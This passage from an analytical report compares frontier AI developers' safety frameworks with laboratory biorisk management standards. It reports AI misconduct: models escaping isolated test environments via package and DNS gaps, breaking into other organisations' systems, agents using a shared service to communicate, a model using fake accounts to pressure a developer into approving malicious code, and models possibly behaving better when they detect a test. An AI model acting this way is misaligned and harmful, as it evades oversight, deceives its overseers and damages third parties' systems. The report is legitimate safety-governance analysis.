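*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards. These included ISO 31000 for general risk management and ISO 14971 for medical devices, but biosafety was not a focus. The standards were stronger on justifying thresholds and on translating test results into likelihood and severity, which the frameworks often leave unstated. The standards also separate the people who manage risk from those who oversee them, and stress that risk management needs enough money and staff.

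The frameworks went further than the standards in other ways. Some commit developers to outside testing, which the standards rarely mention, or to reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 does not explicitly address. Ziosi and colleagues recommended combining the frameworks with the standards. They also noted that ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is very slow for AI.

### The existing management system standard for AI

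ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the closest AI counterpart to ISO 35001. The two standards share a common structure, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages all its AI work. Campos and colleagues listed it among the standards that developers could draw on. Ziosi and colleagues did not examine it in detail because risk management is only one component of the management system it describes.

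The standard applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so a company with a tool for sorting job applications follows the same text as a company training the most capable models in the world. It does not set a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has to stop. Two certified developers could therefore accept very different chances of a catastrophe, just as two laboratories can under CWA 15793.

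### Graded levels and management systems

Anthropic borrowed a different part of biosafety, the idea that more dangerous things need stricter containment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by what they could do. Each level required certain security measures and conditions for release, and a model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe required level 3 protections.

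Biorisk management, by contrast, grew out of dissatisfaction with relying on biosafety levels. Salerno objected that levels don't account for differences in the work, and the same objection would apply to AI if a model's capabilities alone determined its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives reasons to think that the type of work matters too. According to a report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI applies stricter controls during research partly because the models have not finished their safety training and take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. Researchers also run models in larger groups than customers do. In one case they set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem. A model may therefore be much more dangerous in a research cluster than in a chat window.

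The two borrowings overlap. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 policy also had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided with the chief executive whether certain safeguards were sufficient, and a process for reporting non-compliance. Both would fit in a management system. A developer can use levels and still require a new assessment whenever the work changes.

### CWA 15793 applied to an AI developer

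None of these proposals translates CWA 15793 into duties for an AI developer, so the middle column of the table below is this report's interpretation. The right-hand column gives the nearest practice at a developer or in law. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

| What CWA 15793 requires | Possible equivalent at an AI developer | Nearest practice |
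|---|---|---|
| A named senior manager oversees the system | An executive answers for severe risks from training through to release | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, in its 2025 policy |
| An independent adviser can stop unsafe work | Someone outside the research teams can halt a training run | Weak match: OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations |
| A committee reviews biorisk and tracks its actions until they are complete | A committee with technical and security expertise does the same for models | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
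| The laboratory keeps an accurate inventory and controls transfers | The developer lists its models, including unreleased ones, and every copy of their weights | Partial match: OpenAI manages its running research jobs centrally |
| Certain new work needs prior approval | The developer assesses risk before a new training run, or before a model gets new access | OpenAI's safety reviews between stages |
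| Staff record, analyse and learn from incidents | Staff do the same for escapes, misuse and near misses | OpenAI's policy of investigating failed safeguards even if they cause no harm |
| Auditors check the system at planned intervals | People who do not build the models check whether the developer follows its own rules | Annual independent audits under Illinois law, from 2028 |
| Top management reviews the whole system at planned intervals | The chief executive and directors do the same | Partial match: a committee of OpenAI's board oversees decisions about safeguards |

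The biggest gap at AI developers is the lack of an adviser who can stop work. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. On paper, the group has less power than a laboratory's biorisk management adviser. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Gillum and Vogel found that biosafety professionals sometimes keep quiet.

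### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the isolated environment where staff were testing its hacking ability. 日本時事新聞 reports that it reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart also used the service as a message board. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, tightening network access and holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

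On September 20 another agent, which was training on a search task, got around its restrictions in a different way. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but a gap in the filtering of the domain name system (DNS), which translates site names into addresses, let it send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours, though it is unclear from the summary in 日本時事新聞 whether that is counted from the start of the investigation or from an earlier point in the incident.

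A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

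OpenAI says the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided on September 25 to halt development, hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If so, some other training may have continued for several days after the escape.

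OpenAI did not use AMP's headings, but when its response is organized under them, it looks better than CDC's in the 2014 anthrax incident. OpenAI had stated the assumption that safety depended on, and its monitoring caught a failed control within minutes, whereas CDC found its live anthrax by luck. OpenAI then reassessed the system and added two independent layers of blocking. However, the July and September escapes both went through ordinary supporting services, and the second came a month after OpenAI had announced tighter network controls. In this respect, OpenAI's response resembles CDC's narrow response to its 2006 accident.

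OpenAI has since built a central system, the Control Room, that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Output also stops if the Control Room fails. The system shortens the time between an order and its effect, but much of the delay in September may have come from deciding whether to give the order. OpenAI's software now also halts a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to make that decision in such cases.

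### Reviews between research and release

OpenAI now handles a model in three stages and does a safety review of the model and its safeguards before moving from one stage to the next.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train and test it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers that detect misuse, monitoring |
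| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, classifiers, investigations after the fact |

Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Internal deployment changes the risk greatly because the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before internal deployment, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replay records of past coding work to see how it behaves. This is the closest match in the mapping to CWA 15793, since new access triggers a review even if the model has not changed.

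A new training run is harder to assess because nobody can test the finished model beforehand. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It described full safety cases as a goal. Campos and colleagues propose that developers do much of the work before training, by setting the tolerance and thresholds and predicting which mitigations they will need. Only measurements and open-ended testing for unforeseen dangers would remain.

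Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after it fell short in alignment tests. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place, a danger that the rules on nonconformities in CWA 15793 also address.

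Under OpenAI's incident policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. In this respect the policy goes further than CWA 15793, which does not require laboratories to publish anything, but OpenAI still decides what outsiders learn.

### Reporting and audit duties in state law

State laws are beginning to limit that discretion. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that California's law, in force since January 2026, requires published frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Unlike CWA 15793, which does not require outside auditors, an Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. It is the first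 state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Auditors also need a definite standard to check against. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice. If every developer writes its own rules, an auditor can confirm that a company followed them but will struggle to judge whether they were adequate. One of Hadshar's interviewees said that US laboratory inspectors have a similar problem.

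A shared standard would help with this. OpenAI plans to develop voluntary standards with other leading developers, "with or without government support". The participants in CWA 15793 also wrote their own agreement, and they did not specify what level of risk was acceptable. AI developers writing their own standard would have the same incentive to leave that level unspecified.

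## Whether the assumptions behind AMP hold for AI models

The case for modeling an AI developer's risk management on AMP depends on five premises. Nobody seems to have published them as a single argument, so the list below is reconstructed from what each part of AMP requires.

1. Staff can identify the hazard before work starts (assessment).
2. They can rank harms by likelihood and severity, and set an acceptable level of risk (assessment).
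3. Controls reduce the risk by a known amount (mitigation).
4. Routine data on incidents and audits say something about rare catastrophes (performance).
5. The organisation acts on its findings even when this costs it money or time against rivals (performance).

Biology doesn't fully satisfy any of these, so the useful question is how much worse AI does on each.

### Identifying the hazard before work starts

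A laboratory that orders a tuberculosis culture can look up how the bacteria spread and which drugs treat the disease, but an AI developer has no such reference for a model it hasn't trained yet. Its staff learn much of what the model can do by testing it after training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers catastrophic risks from the company's own models, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities (what a model can do and tends to do) "might change suddenly with scale".

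Tests don't always establish the limits of a model's abilities either. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit.

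The best reply is that a new model's abilities may differ only modestly from what its developer expects. METR's results were consistent with Mythos 5 being a roughly on-trend advance, and METR still judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. If most new models stay near the trend, a developer can forecast their abilities well enough to plan tests and safeguards before training.

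A developer also knows in advance which tools, data and network access it will give a model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that many developers' frameworks concentrate on what models can do or tend to do, and pay less systematic attention to the models' access and surroundings. Older industries have methods for examining such conditions. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team goes through a process and asks what would happen if each quantity were absent, or higher or lower than the design intends. A developer needs no knowledge of the finished model to ask what would happen if it had more network access than planned. Ziosi and colleagues cautioned that engineers developed such methods for bounded, predictable systems, so they may miss complex interactions.

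Biology has the same weakness when researchers create something new. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories working with listed dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, pass FBI background checks and undergo inspections. Like the fixed lists that Salerno criticised, the program's list misses dangerous pathogens that someone could engineer. Informed experts disagree about how risky such a pathogen would be, because it doesn't exist yet. This is an occasional problem for most laboratories, which work with familiar organisms, but a frontier AI developer faces it with every new model.

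### Ranking risks and setting an acceptable level

Some dangerous industries state acceptable risk as a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite UK nuclear power, where the regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the usual principle is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, such a threshold shows that harm is possible but leaves out much of what determines how likely it is. For example, a model that can find flaws in hospital software is more dangerous if many criminals want to attack hospitals and few hospitals install updates, but these conditions don't affect its test score.

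Developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Suppose each release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a tenth compared with the release before, and the developer considers that increase acceptable. After ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), although the developer found each increase acceptable. Using competitors' models as the baseline makes this worse, since each company can then cite the others' models to justify the risk of its own.

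AMP arguably needs a ranking of risks more than it needs exact numbers. Laboratories manage with a simple risk matrix, and researchers have begun to develop better methods for AI. In one method that Ziosi and colleagues describe, a team picks a representative attack, breaks it into steps, estimates how often each step succeeds without AI, and uses test results to estimate how much a model helps. Researchers have built nine models of cyberattacks this way. The method should work less well for a loss of human control over AI, because there is no relevant history from which to estimate a baseline.

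Anthropic's risk ratings show how hard it is to set a limit. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the August report. Without numbers, it's hard to know how much the risk grew or how much further the rating could rise before Anthropic had to stop.

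In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company and its reviewer can apparently agree about the overall risk while remaining unsure whether the models have crossed a threshold. That level of agreement is enough for deciding which risks to work on first, but it is a poor basis for a rule about when to stop.

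Biologists haven't solved this problem either, since CWA 15793 sets no limit. But they have better data on familiar agents, such as the dose that infects people and the share of patients who die.

### How much the controls reduce the risk

A laboratory can measure how well a treatment kills anthrax spores, as CDC did after the 2014 incident. The result applies to one strain and one procedure, but other laboratories can repeat the test, and testing does not change how quickly the spores die.

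Safety training has no comparable test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were in a test. If the latter is true, good test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave in real use.

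Anthropic's risk report rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" by the company's controls in the worst case, where misalignment is both widespread and unknown to the company. The argument that such harm is improbable therefore depends mostly on that misalignment being absent.

Usage safeguards are easier to measure. A developer can send a filter 1,000 requests for help with a weapon and count how many it blocks, which is fairly close to counting surviving spores. The result is less stable than the laboratory's, because people who want the information will try new wordings. The filter also works only while it is running. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, and revised one of its past assessments of chemical and biological risk for the worse.

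Laboratories make mistakes of that kind too. In both the anthrax incident and the case of the wrongly certified biosafety cabinet, a good test existed but nobody did it properly. The same is true of the classifier gap, and AMP is well suited to preventing such mistakes. Safety training has a deeper problem, because nobody yet has a test whose results reliably carry over to real use. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on AI controls in general as "severely limited", partly because many are recent and some have no sustained record in real conditions.

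The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to account for tests that underestimate a model and safeguards that people get around or turn off. This is sensible, but choosing the size of the margin requires some idea of how badly the controls might fail.

### What incidents and audits say about catastrophes

Public databases of AI incidents are weak evidence about catastrophes. Ziosi and colleagues note that many rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. Some of the worst possible events have never happened, so the databases cannot include them. Biosafety has a similar problem, because nobody pools outcome data from laboratories.

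A developer's internal records are much better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in the test environment that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the internet.

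Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

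No laboratory could do this, because a biosafety officer who learns of a new kind of spill can't replay the past year's experiments to see whether that kind of spill had happened before. The episode also supports outside review, since preparing for the review exposed the gap in the first search.

These near misses also gave information about causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents published with earlier models, so the routine data did give a warning, though it did not prevent the incidents.

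Even a very large record is weaker evidence about catastrophes than it seems. When an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. For 481 million transcripts without a catastrophe, the limit is roughly 1 in 160 million. At that rate, a developer whose models produced 1.6 billion transcripts would expect about ten catastrophes. The calculation also assumes that future models will behave like past ones, which becomes less safe to assume with each new model.

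People can also read the same incident in different ways. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later walked back. On that reading, Anthropic only had to fix the test environment. But if the models' willingness to do harm was part of the cause, the same thing could happen anywhere they have access to real systems.

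### Acting on findings that cost money or time

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Benton, who was leaving to join METR, did not consider Anthropic an exception. Its incidents had been less severe than OpenAI's, which Benton attributed partly to luck.

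Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to Calvin's similar criticism by listing decisions that had cost the company money, including supporting California's AI law, delaying a model called Mythos and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial, but thought that other considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. OpenAI's pause in September is further evidence that a leading developer will sometimes stop.

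These examples show that companies sometimes accept a cost, but AMP requires more than that. A laboratory's biorisk adviser has the authority to stop work before anyone knows how much stopping will cost. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right about the facts, but a company that decides case by case is least likely to slow down or stop when a rival is close behind.

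Laboratories feel some of this pressure too, from grant deadlines and colleagues who resent delays. The difference is that a government can close them. By 2016 the Federal Select Agent Program had suspended or revoked the permission of about 10 of roughly 300 organisations, so a US laboratory with listed agents has a strong reason to act on what it finds.

Outside reviewers can supply some of that pressure for AI. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that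 the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had occurred, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is the clearest test of these premises so far. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review of Anthropic's internal report was fairly light, and the reviewers lacked the deeper access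 that Anthropic has since granted. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The assessment's conclusion that risk is low was probably right but won't last. If risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, the developer needs a new argument for the next model. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the company might repeat the assessment on a more dangerous model and get the same answer.

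For mitigation, it means that safety has not yet depended much on the controls. Similarly, if a laboratory has had no infections because it works with a weakened strain, its record shows little about whether its cabinets would contain the natural strain. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

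A defender of AMP could argue that using a weakened strain is a legitimate control, since it is a form of substitution. An AI developer could do the same by working only with less capable models. But frontier developers exist to build more capable models, so they remove this control with every release.

The result is more encouraging for performance. An outside reviewer checked whether the remaining risk was acceptable and said publicly that the evidence was inadequate, which is much of what performance involves in AMP. It is less clear whether such findings lead to better assessments. METR (2026) had come to a similar view in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence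 in the original report, for which Anthropic had used a staff survey with a small sample and counted a missing answer as a "no". Both reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion on grounds other than those it had published, but the reviews cover different risks, so they don't show that Anthropic ignored the earlier criticism.

### Combining checklists with risk assessment

In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommended checklists for threats with well-understood controls and case-by-case risk assessment for the rest. This combination offers a way to manage a technology whose risks are only partly known. Checklists are clear, require less expertise from inspectors and catch steps that even experts forget. A checklist could catch a fault like the misconfigured test environment at Anthropic's partner, because checking whether a supposedly isolated system can reach the internet doesn't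 require a theory of what the model might try to do.

Canada already regulates pathogens in this way. It sets especially strict rules for a list of known dangerous agents, but also requires a licence for any potentially dangerous research on pathogens, including newly engineered ones. To get a licence, an organisation must assess the risks and plan how to control them from the start of the research to the publication of its results. Anderson-Samways and Acharya thought the Canadian system better than the US one, though probably far from perfect. Reformers have proposed making the US programme more risk-based, without success. It is unclear why, but inspectors may lack the expertise, or CDC may fear liability if an assessment turns out to be wrong.

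Both countries regulate research as well as finished products. The equivalent for AI would be to license training as well as release. By late 2021 the US programme had prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments. Anderson-Samways and Acharya concluded that the programme had probably reduced risk, but they relied on published studies and interviews with three former CDC officials rather than accident rates. They also acknowledged that some of their lessons for AI came from general arguments about regulation. Hiring would be harder for AI, since governments have struggled to recruit people with the right skills.

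They suggested that where risk assessment is unreliable, it may be necessary to slow or pause AI development, or to invest in safety, until better methods exist. METR's October review describes something close to that situation, in which the risk is probably low but the methods might not detect an increase. Acting on the suggestion would require someone to decide how unreliable an assessment must be before development slows, and to apply that decision to every developer at once. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* in September that the chief executives of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If only the willing companies took part, the others would gain an advantage. US policy on engineered pathogens has a similar gap because it binds only organisations that receive federal funding.
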